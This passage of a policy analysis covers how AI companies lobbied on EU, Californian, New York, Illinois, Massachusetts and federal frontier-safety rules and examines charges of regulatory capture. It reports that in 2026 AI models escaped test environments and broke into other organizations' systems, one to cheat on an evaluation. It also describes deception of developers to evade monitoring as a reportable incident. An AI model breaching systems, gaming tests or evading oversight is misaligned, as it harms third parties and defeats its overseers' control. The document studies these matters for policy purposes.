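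She did not name the recipients. Huxiu lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, but adds that the Commission had not published a full list. In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after incidents that summer in which their models broke into other organizations' computers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays that report and adds that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said these requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, as the August requests had, so Euronews was probably naming two of the August recipients. The evidence of receiving a safety request is therefore strongest for OpenAI and Anthropic and weaker for Google. Whether Meta or xAI received one is not publicly known.

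According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

So far, there is no public sign that the Commission has treated companies outside the Code more harshly, although it had said they might receive more requests. The companies it has questioned most openly are signatories to every chapter. The Commission based its copyright requests on whether a company had published its summary and answered earlier questions, which both signatories and non-signatories could fail to do. Virkkunen said the safety requests left out some providers because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. That may have helped signatories,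 who meet the AI Office regularly in a joint task force, but she did not name the providers.

Serious incidents are an obvious reason to question OpenAI and Anthropic first, whether or not they had signed the Code. The Huxiu article reports that Meta's Muse Spark also broke into an outside system during a test. If the Commission pursues that case, Meta's refusal to sign could matter. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that causes harm during testing before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to manage risks during development too, so the AI Office can hold them to that promise while the legal question remains open. Meta has made no such promise under the Code and could argue that the Act did not yet apply.

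## SB 53 in 2025: OpenAI asks for harmonization and Anthropic endorses

While the companies were deciding whether to sign the Code, California was writing its replacement for SB 1047. Senator Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill on 9 July 2025, the day before the Commission published the Code. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI registered no position on it, but asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's rules by signing the Code or making a safety agreement with a federal agency.

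### From liability to disclosure

Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Carnegie Endowment president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes led Newsom's expert group. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025 and endorsed no particular bill.

In his veto message, Newsom had complained that SB 1047 was not based on evidence. The group responded by proposing to require companies to supply the evidence. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 16 July analysis of the bill, quotes the group's reasoning at length. The group argued that developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do, so officials who cannot see the test results have to guess at the risks. It drew a comparison with the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer.

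The group thought disclosure was not enough because developers do not fully understand the risks of their own models. Its slogan was "trust but verify", and it called outside evaluation essential to the verifying. Thousands of outsiders are willing to look for problems, and they come from more varied backgrounds than a company's staff and can be free of commercial ties to the developer.

This approach relied less on liability than SB 1047, which depended heavily on the threat of lawsuits to make companies careful. The group argued that companies might reduce their exposure to lawsuits by disclosing their practices and letting outsiders verify them. They would also have a reason to improve their safety work, because anyone could compare it with their rivals'. Wiener now describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre.

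Under SB 1047, a developer that published a plan and followed it could still have lost in court if its model caused a disaster and the judge found the plan inadequate. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek penalties only if a company fails to publish or report what the law requires, breaks its own plan, or misleads the public. People harmed by a model can still sue under other laws.

### What the law requires

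Most of the duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The company must review the framework every year. Within 30 days of a material change, it must publish the new version and explain why it made the change.

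The law does not specify how strict the framework must be. A company could set its danger threshold very high, publish it, and release a risky model without breaking the law. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not prohibit the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report gives basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and larger companies must also summarize their risk assessments and the results. Developers can include this information in the system card that many already publish with a new model. Every three months, normally, larger companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks that arise when their own staff use a model before release.

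Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
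- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The theft of a model's weights is therefore not reportable on its own, as it would have been under SB 1047.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of these incidents. These employees may tell the attorney general, federal authorities or their managers about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger involves no illegal conduct. The larger companies must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

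### What the legislature removed

On 16 July, before SB 53 was weakened, Wiener agreed to make it stricter by adopting the Assembly privacy committee's proposals. These were annual independent audits, a 24-hour deadline for reporting urgent incidents, and a duty to report when a model first crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds. The committee compared a company that assesses itself to a student who grades their own exam. It delayed the audits until 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop.

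The audit requirement stayed in the bill for seven weeks. In a second analysis, dated 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed how the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the July version with the law and with the requests of a coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce.

| Subject | July version | Law | The coalition's request |
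|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None | None in the letters the committee quoted |
| Changing which developers the law covers | The attorney general could do so by regulation | The Department of Technology makes recommendations to the legislature | Do not give the attorney general this power |
| Detail in the framework | "Specific detail" | A description of the company's approach | Allow more general descriptions |
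| Risks from internal use | Published online | Confidential summaries to the state | Less specific public disclosure |
| Stolen weights | Always reportable | Reportable only after death or injury | Fewer vague triggers for reports |
| False statements | Prohibited if material | Good-faith, reasonable statements are exempt | Require proof of intent |
| Whistleblowers | Included contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees only | Do not define contractors as employees |
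| Time to correct a violation | 30 days for minor first violations | None | At least 60 days |

The law resembles the coalition's requests closely enough to suggest that the coalition had some influence. On contractors, the legislature went further than the coalition had asked. The coalition had objected to calling contractors employees because it feared confusion in employment law, but it suggested protecting both groups as "covered persons".

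It is unclear who asked for the audits to be removed. The coalition wrote its July letter before the committee added the audits, and its September letter, as the committee reproduced it, does not mention them. The committee did not name any company. The objection was already common, since people who commented on the working group's draft report that spring had warned that there were too few qualified auditors and no agreed standards. Removing the audits took away much of the verification that the working group had called essential. A large developer must disclose how far it involved outside evaluators, but it can comply by disclosing that it involved none.

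The coalition's first request was that the law cover dangerous models regardless of the developer's size, and it cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. The legislature instead raised the revenue threshold, which exempted more companies from the full duties. The barrier version of the capture account predicts that a bill's supporters will resist such exemptions, but here the opponents resisted them.

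### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom on 11 August, while SB 53 was before the Assembly. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), did not mention the bill by name. He asked the state to avoid duplicating other governments' rules, and noted that the Code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering.

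Lehane proposed that California treat frontier developers as compliant "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" such as the Code, or when they make a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency. OpenAI already had such an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, which was to evaluate the national security-related capabilities of OpenAI's models. He also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that large companies could more easily bear.

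Lehane argued that federal agencies could run tests that a state could not, because they had access to sensitive information and national security experts. Jason Kwon had argued much the same against SB 1047. The argument is weaker against SB 53, which requires companies to publish their own assessments but does not require California to test anything. Lehane also warned that Chinese companies would probably ignore state laws and benefit from the burden on their American competitors, but he did not estimate the size of that burden or benefit.

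When OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day, it added a warning about the roughly 1,000 AI bills then before state legislatures. It compared their possible effect on AI to the effect of California's 1970 environmental quality law on housing, which it said the law had made much harder to build.

The letter was still a change from 2024, when OpenAI wanted California to leave frontier safety to the federal government. OpenAI now accepted that the state could have requirements, and it pointed to a detailed set of duties it was willing to meet.

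### What the proposal would have changed

The effect on each company depended on what it had done about the Code a few weeks earlier.

| Company | Position on the Code | Status in California under OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All three chapters | Compliant through the Code, and also through its agreement with CAISI |
| Anthropic | All three chapters | Compliant through the Code |
| xAI | Safety and security chapter only | Unclear |
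| Meta | Refused to sign | Bound by the state's rules unless it made a federal agreement |

Under OpenAI's proposal, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have had anything more to do in California. Anthropic's later endorsement of SB 53 is more informative because the bill directly imposed duties that the proposal would have let Anthropic avoid.

Lehane did not say whether signing only one chapter would count. xAI could have argued that it should, since SB 53 is about catastrophic risk and xAI had signed the chapter on that subject. California could have replied that SB 53 is also a transparency law, so xAI would need to sign the transparency chapter too, although that chapter mostly covers technical documentation for regulators and business customers.

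Of the four companies, only Meta would clearly have remained under the state's rules, but it could have escaped them by making an agreement with a federal agency. Lehane said only that such an agreement had to be oriented toward safety. The proposal is therefore better evidence for the weakening version of the capture account than for the barrier version, even though it might look like an attempt to burden a rival.

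There is a reasonable case for accepting the Code as a substitute for SB 53, since in most respects it requires more safety work. If a company followed the Code faithfully, making it also prove compliance with SB 53 would add paperwork and perhaps little safety.

But under Lehane's proposal, a company would have qualified by signing the Code, whether or not it complied. He did not say what would happen in California if a signatory withdrew from the Code or broke its commitments. Signing would also have protected a company from penalties in California for seven months before anyone in Europe could impose any, because SB 53 was due to take effect in January 2026 and the Commission could not enforce the corresponding duties until August.

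Californians would also have received less information. Under the Code, companies give most of the detail only to the AI Office, whereas SB 53 makes publication the default. Lehane did not explain how California would learn of incidents or what would protect employees who reported dangers.

The federal route was even looser. An agreement to let CAISI test for certain capabilities could have replaced the duties to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents. The blogger nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, called the whole request "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that companies would choose the most convenient regulator. That description fits the federal route better than the European one, because the Code is not an easy alternative for a company that intends to follow it.

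### How far the law defers to federal rules

The final text of SB 53 accepts the idea of harmonization but uses a much stricter version of it, and only for incident reports:

1. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter.
2. A developer tells the office that it intends to comply by meeting the federal standard.
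3. California then treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it actually meets that standard.
4. If the developer falls short, it has violated California law.
5. If the federal standard stops being equivalent, the office must withdraw the designation.

A company cannot qualify by signing an agreement, although Lehane's proposal would have allowed that. It cannot use the Code either, because only federal standards count. The duties to publish a framework and a transparency report still apply in full, whatever a company has agreed with the federal government or the EU. A company may still save work by writing one framework for both California and the EU, since SB 53 requires it to describe how it takes account of international standards.

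The version of the bill that the privacy committee printed in July did not contain this provision, so the legislature added it within a few weeks of OpenAI's letter. That timing is consistent with OpenAI having some influence, but the working group had also suggested that states use federal expertise, and the legislature could have taken the idea from there.

After Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (Fortune, 2025). The law accepted the principle of harmonization but gave OpenAI very little of the exemption it had sought. By August 2026, after its own cybersecurity incidents, OpenAI was asking California for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

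### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic announced its support on 8 September, three days after the amendments that removed the audits. It had not been among the bill's registered supporters in July. Like OpenAI, Anthropic (2025) preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but unlike OpenAI it backed the bill, because it did not expect Congress to act in time. Amodei had held the same view of Congress in 2024.

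Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalize what it and many other developers already did. It published its own safety framework and detailed system cards, and it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, but not Meta or xAI, as companies with similar approaches.

Anthropic argued that a law was needed even if the leading companies already did all this voluntarily, because they might stop. Suppose two companies both publish their risk assessments before every release. If one stops, it can release models sooner and give its critics less information, while the other loses business by continuing. Each has a reason to stop, even if both would prefer that neither did. Anthropic argued that a legal duty would remove this incentive and create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional".

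Under SB 53, a company can no longer quietly abandon its framework, but it can adopt a weaker one if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. Competitive pressure could therefore still lower standards, though outsiders would be able to see it.

The argument also comes close to what critics mean by capture. Under the condition for gaining from a rule, Anthropic's extra cost, c, was near zero because it already did the work. Its gain, g, was the business it would otherwise lose to rivals that cut back, a loss it openly wanted to prevent. But rivals that kept up their existing practice would pay little more than Anthropic did, so the rule would mainly stop them from gaining an advantage by cutting back later. This benefits Anthropic competitively, but it differs from imposing new costs on rivals in the hope that they fail.

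Anthropic also wanted the law strengthened. It thought the compute threshold might miss some powerful models, that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and precautions, and that regulators should be able to update the rules. The last two requests would have restored some of what the legislature had just removed: the duty to describe the framework in specific detail and the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered. Anthropic did not ask the legislature to restore the audits.

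Anthropic made these requests on its website, as improvements to pursue later. Its letter to the legislature, as the privacy committee reproduced it, contains none of them and says only that no major law is perfect. Anthropic did not make its support for SB 53 depend on the requests, whereas in 2024 it had attached conditions to its support for SB 1047.

Anthropic said it preferred SB 53 because the bill relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". That was harsher than its verdict in August 2024, when it judged that the amended SB 1047 would probably do more good than harm. A comparison with its 2024 requests helps explain why it found the new bill easier to endorse. The legislature had refused six of them, and SB 53 satisfies five:

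- Cloud providers do not have to check their customers.
- Developers do not have to keep test records that let others repeat their tests.
- The definition of catastrophic risk has no catch-all category and excludes lawful activity by the federal government.
- The whistleblower rules leave out contractors.
- Developers have 15 days, not 72 hours, to report most incidents.

The sixth request was to protect whistleblowers only when they reported false statements or breaches of a company's protocol. SB 53 protects them more broadly.

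SB 53's general design is also close to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024, but it lacks the liability that Anthropic was then relying on to make companies' plans good. Amodei warned in August 2024 that transparency alone would not be enough, and Anthropic did not explain why it now accepted a law with that weakness. Newsom had already vetoed a bill built on liability, so Anthropic may have judged that a transparency law was the most it could get.

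The endorsement carried some risk. No other frontier developer had registered support, nine trade associations opposed the bill or demanded changes, and Newsom could still have vetoed it. The Trump administration had also recently supported a ban on state AI laws. But the Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill 37 to 0, and the bill required little that Anthropic did not already do. The endorsement is good evidence that Anthropic wanted a disclosure law, but weaker evidence that it would accept a law that was expensive to obey.

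### The other companies and their trade associations

OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI do not appear on the legislature's lists of supporters or opponents. The lists record formal positions, so a company missing from them may still have lobbied in private or through an association.

**Meta** gave the bill qualified approval. Before Newsom's decision, spokesperson Jim Cullinan said Meta favored regulation that balanced safeguards with innovation and that SB 53 was a step in that direction, though it had areas for improvement, according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. After the signing, another spokesperson called it "a positive step". Meta had opposed SB 1047, and one of its main complaints was that the bill would have made it responsible for altered copies of its open-weight models. SB 53 did not hold Meta responsible for those copies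 in the same way.

GovTech, however, described Meta and OpenAI as among the largest and most vocal opponents of SB 53, which is hard to reconcile with the official lists and Meta's own statements. GovTech may have been counting lobbying and political donations as well as public statements, since it mentioned heavy lobbying late in the session and the technology industry's donations to political groups. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that Meta had set up one such group in California, and that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman were backing another, called Leading the Future. It described the groups' mission as discouraging AI regulation. Such spending shows a company's or founder's general attitude to regulation, but not that either company tried to defeat SB 53.

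Google, Microsoft and xAI registered no position on SB 53. Google had opposed SB 1047, so its absence from the list of opponents suggests that it found SB 53 more tolerable. xAI took no position even though Musk had publicly backed the much stricter SB 1047 a year earlier. Neither company's silence is evidence that it supported SB 53.

**Andreessen Horowitz** remained critical. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said that the law put startups at a disadvantage and that lawmakers should target harmful uses of AI instead of telling engineers how to build it. The firm had made the same argument against SB 1047 in 2024, but it fits SB 53 less well. A startup below the revenue threshold does not have to publish a framework, and most startups never train a model large enough for the law to cover. A startup that trained one would have to publish a few basic facts about the model, report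 incidents and protect whistleblowers.

Trade associations opposed SB 53 most openly. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group came out against it in July, and by September the Business Software Association, the Consumer Technology Association and a Los Angeles business federation had joined them. The Chamber of Progress called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and said detailed reports would expose companies' strategies and weaknesses. It also objected to a $100 million threshold for computing costs, but the July text contained no such threshold.

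The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies, including the trade association TechNet, said they would oppose the bill unless lawmakers changed it. In July they compared publishing a developer's cybersecurity practices to a bank posting the locations of its cameras and the routines of its guards. The legislature partly addressed this concern by asking for less detail and allowing companies to redact information that might endanger their security. In September the coalition welcomed the improvements but still objected to quarterly reports on internal use, whistleblower rules for a single industry, and a possible $1 million penalty for a paperwork error.

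The privacy committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments. But the United States Studies Centre reported that the lobby groups still opposed the bill after Newsom signed it. Their July letter referred to "competing viewpoints in industry" and urged the legislature not to give some companies an advantage over others. The associations therefore knew that companies in the industry disagreed with one another, and their opposition does not show what companies that had not registered a position thought of the bill.

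### David Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He argued that too many people were pretending that AI could not threaten humanity. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI adviser, replied on X on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

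The dispute was partly about who should regulate. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted that the White House had supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Anthropic had called "too blunt" before endorsing SB 53. Axios also asked whether each side was being hypocritical, since Sacks and some of his colleagues came from wealthy technology circles and Anthropic was raising and spending billions to advance the technology it said people should fear.

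Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects. Amodei replied more fully on 21 October, writing that Anthropic had consistently preferred a federal standard and had opposed the moratorium because it would have blocked state laws without replacing them. He said that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had supported this exemption and proposed an early version of it. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense.

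The legislative record supports Amodei on the exemption. When the privacy committee added a revenue threshold in July, originally $100 million, the committee noted in its analysis that Anthropic had recently suggested that figure in its own proposal. A company trying to burden small competitors would not normally propose to exempt them.

His point about customers is less convincing. A startup that builds a product on Claude is a customer, but one that trains its own frontier model is a competitor, and Anthropic could value the first kind while wanting to hold back the second. The exemption is the better answer because it covers both kinds of startup. Neither point addresses larger rivals such as Meta and xAI, which the law does cover. Amodei also reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, which shows how strong its market position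 had become and that it could easily afford to comply.

Sacks had weak grounds for holding Anthropic principally responsible, at least for SB 53. Wiener wrote the bill, based on a report by a group that Newsom had appointed, and three advocacy organizations sponsored it. Anthropic endorsed it in the last days of the session, after the main decisions. Anthropic's clearest known influence on the text was the revenue threshold, which narrowed the law.

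To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, Sacks would also have needed to show that Anthropic had moved policy away from the public interest. He offered a motive and claimed that startups were harmed, but SB 53 exempts most startups. His charge would be stronger against a law that imposed costly duties on small developers or restricted open-weight models. He was still making the charge in August 2026, when Fortune (2026) summarized his view that Anthropic used fear to win strict rules that only it could easily meet. SB 53 doesn't fit that description well, because OpenAI, Google and Microsoft already followed practices similar to those it requires.

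## State and federal bills after SB 53: companies change position

After Newsom signed SB 53, the companies had to take positions on frontier safety bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, and on a federal law that might replace them all. OpenAI had asked California in August 2025 to accept other governments' rules in place of its own, but a year later it was asking the state for stricter rules. Anthropic backed the strictest state proposal of 2026 and then circulated a draft federal bill that many safety advocates thought too weak.

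### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act, its frontier safety law, with a requirement for independent audits. The requirement was removed after months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry, according to *Show Your Work*, a paper from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the reduced version in December 2025.

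Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, holds OpenAI largely responsible. He said in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* that the company had watered down the law by pressing Hochul to keep it close to California's. Calvin is not neutral, since OpenAI subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on SB 53. But Chris Lehane of OpenAI described a similar method, telling Politico that the company's lobbyists had had particular success with the governors of both states, who worried that they would lose part of the AI economy if a law was too strict. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one party had engineered his decisions.

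Both OpenAI and Anthropic now claim to have backed these laws. Anthropic lists SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU Code among the rules it has advocated. OpenAI published a similar list in September 2026 (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). OpenAI overstates its support for SB 53, since it registered no position on the bill in 2025 and the proposal in its letter to Newsom would have exempted it from most of the bill's duties.

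In Illinois, OpenAI backed two very different bills within about a month. The first was SB 3444, which would have shielded AI companies from liability for mass-casualty disasters. PPC Land reports that Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified for it, arguing that state laws could work if they led toward "harmonization with federal systems". The bill required a company to have a public safety plan, but experts told Fortune (2026) that its approach to liability was markedly weak and that it was unlikely to pass. A rival bill, SB 3261, would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

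Harmonization is a poor argument for a liability shield, because a shield reduces what a company may owe its victims whether or not any other state has the same rule. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is some of the clearest evidence in 2026 for the version of the capture account in which companies try to weaken regulation.

In May, OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, as did Anthropic. Like SB 53, the bill requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, but it also requires them to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The trade associations NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, arguing that an audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. California's legislature had removed the audit requirement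 from its own bill in 2025 after similar objections, but Illinois kept its requirement and enacted SB 315 in July 2026. GBH (2026) reported that Beauclarine Thomas, who leads Anthropic's work with state and local governments, called it "the strongest AI safety bill".

OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 does not fit the weakening version well. Calvin had expected the company to ask Illinois to drop the audits and copy the other two states. He told Politico that OpenAI's earlier lobbying had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard", while its approach in Illinois looked more like a deliberate reset. Still, the audits are a modest burden for a company that means to keep its promises, because the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework, and the developer decides how strict that framework is.

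### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

Lehane calls OpenAI's state strategy "reverse federalism". Because Congress is deadlocked, OpenAI wants a few large states to pass similar laws. Developers would then face nearly the same duties across much of the country, which would amount to a national standard that Congress could later write into federal law.

He made the argument most fully in July, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). He wanted every state law to contain three elements: a safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. California had established the disclosure rules, New York had shown that another state could adopt them, and Illinois had added a way to verify what companies disclosed. Lehane warned that if states added much more, regulators would struggle to enforce the laws and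 developers would spend money on compliance that they could have spent on safety. He was especially worried about startups, although SB 53 places most of its duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

Lehane also argued that states should not manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, because federal experts have the resources and the access to classified systems that such work needs. OpenAI had used this argument in 2024 to oppose SB 1047 as a whole. By 2026, the company was using it only to limit what a state law should contain.

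Lehane explained the strategy to Politico by saying that California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate AI anyway, so the only question was what kind of rules they would choose. He modeled it on the technology industry's data privacy campaign, in which lobbyists obtained near-identical laws in many states while Congress failed to pass one. Privacy advocates widely regarded those laws as giveaways, particularly because they prevented people from suing over violations. Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time, partly because they could help reverse growing public opposition to AI.

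There is a good case for uniform rules when differences between states add paperwork without improving safety. But whether a requirement differs from other states' rules doesn't determine whether it is worthwhile. Illinois departed from the common model by requiring audits, and OpenAI praised it. When Massachusetts proposed to go further, OpenAI objected that inconsistency would cause confusion. Lehane encouraged states to experiment, but only on subjects other than frontier safety, such as youth protection and electricity. A state that followed his advice could not try stricter frontier safety rules until OpenAI's preferred model changed.

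### Political spending

The companies and their leaders also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political network that OpenAI president Greg Brockman helps fund, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. By May 2026 it had spent well over $1 million against the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's lead sponsor, according to Politico. Other political committees, backed by Meta and Google, had together spent $10.7 million on ten California legislative races. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI regulation.

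Brockman donated personally, so his donations do not prove that OpenAI opposed the RAISE Act. They make OpenAI's later claim to support the bill less convincing, though, because a legislator who sees what happened to Bores may hesitate to sponsor the next one. Anthropic's gift is consistent with its public positions, but a company that wanted regulation for commercial reasons would make the same gift, so it is weak evidence of motive.

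### Federal preemption and Anthropic's June framework

President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in November 2025 and signed an executive order against state AI laws a month later. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that replacing those laws would take a bipartisan compromise in Congress, even with the president and the courts involved.

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Anthropic had held roughly this view since 2024, but now it said what would count as rigorous. The company wrote that federal law should be "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous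 AI deployments*.

That framework would require developers of the most capable models to test them, publish summaries of the results, submit to independent evaluation, maintain security programs and issue regular risk reports. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the framework would also give the government authority "to block or deter dangerous deployments". According to The Decoder, Anthropic proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, to stop companies from choosing lenient ones.

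The framework would let federal law override state law only in a few areas, such as licensing evaluators and closely related reporting duties. In unclear cases, states would keep their authority. Anthropic (2026) added that complying with the federal rules should not by itself give a company immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption against liability under state law. OpenAI had supported a liability shield in Illinois two months earlier.

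About a week after Anthropic's statement, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, thought the draft was the best federal framework yet for frontier safety. But he wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) that it would do more harm than good unless Congress amended it, because it would preempt state laws so broadly.

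OpenAI was more favorable. Lehane called the draft a productive step, with many provisions "worthy of support", and named the duties OpenAI wanted in a federal law: independent audits, incident reporting, strong security standards and whistleblower protections. This list addresses a weakness in OpenAI's case against SB 1047. In 2024, the company asked for federal policy without naming any duty that Congress should impose on frontier developers.

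Other industry leaders made broader proposals that summer. Sam Altman suggested an American-led international forum that would set standards, analyze risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a paper with his own ideas in mid-July. Mark Zuckerberg asked for lower barriers to open models in an August essay. Altman's and Zuckerberg's proposals would have suited their own companies. OpenAI sells access to closed models, so a forum that decides who receives the technology could also help decide who OpenAI's customers are. Lower barriers to open models would have suited Meta because it was releasing open weights again.

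### The Hugging Face break-in and SB 53

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. Anthropic and Meta reported similar breakouts within days, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

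California's SB 53 did not require any of these disclosures. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the Hugging Face incident fell short of the law's reporting threshold. Most of the law's reporting duties depend on death, injury or catastrophic harm. One instead covers models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into a company to cheat on a test may not meet that condition.

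SB 1047's broader definition would have covered a model that acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been harmed. Lawyers could have argued over whether this break-in qualified, but the developer would have had only 72 hours to decide. Senator Wiener told Pho that California should have kept SB 1047's definition.

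On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law, although Anthropic had listed improvements it wanted when it endorsed the bill.

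In September, Lehane also proposed requiring developers to notify victims. If a model got past another organization's security during development and materially accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or confidential information, the developer would have to give that organization prompt written notice. These proposals closely match the July incident, but they would do less about a model that deceived its own developer without accessing anyone else's computers, or one whose attack failed. Lehane said OpenAI was still working out which other serious incidents companies should have to report to the federal government.

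Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could become a "moat" around established companies, because newer developers would have to pay for staff, monitoring technology and internal committees, which would slow them down. He also thought the protections might be necessary.

The moat argument has some support in OpenAI's own statements, though not in any figures. The company said its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research". By the time it asked for the law, it had already done part of this work, expanding its monitoring of models during training and evaluation and monitoring everything its next model, Astra, did. The request therefore matches the prediction that companies favor rules close to their existing practice. But SB 53's revenue threshold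 would exempt small developers unless the legislature lowered it, and OpenAI did not ask for that.

OpenAI had other reasons to make the request. Its models had just attacked another company, it had filed for a public listing, and regulators and investors had reason to doubt its controls. It may equally have learned something from the incident. Lehane wrote that OpenAI now supported some bills it had not endorsed before, after "reconsidering in light of the recent jump in capabilities". The timing suggests that the incident and the new capabilities mattered more than any change in OpenAI's competitive position.

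### Massachusetts and independent evaluation

Massachusetts came closer than any other state to requiring that outsiders assess how dangerous a model is. The state Senate passed the proposal on 24 July as part of an economic development bill. It applies to AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $3 million, according to 中财网's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026).

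An amendment in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) sets out how the evaluations would work:

1. The developer publishes a risk report on the models it has released, and on any internal model that is materially more capable. It updates the report at least every 180 days.
2. It hires an outside evaluator within 30 days of each report, and has an evaluation done at least every 120 days.
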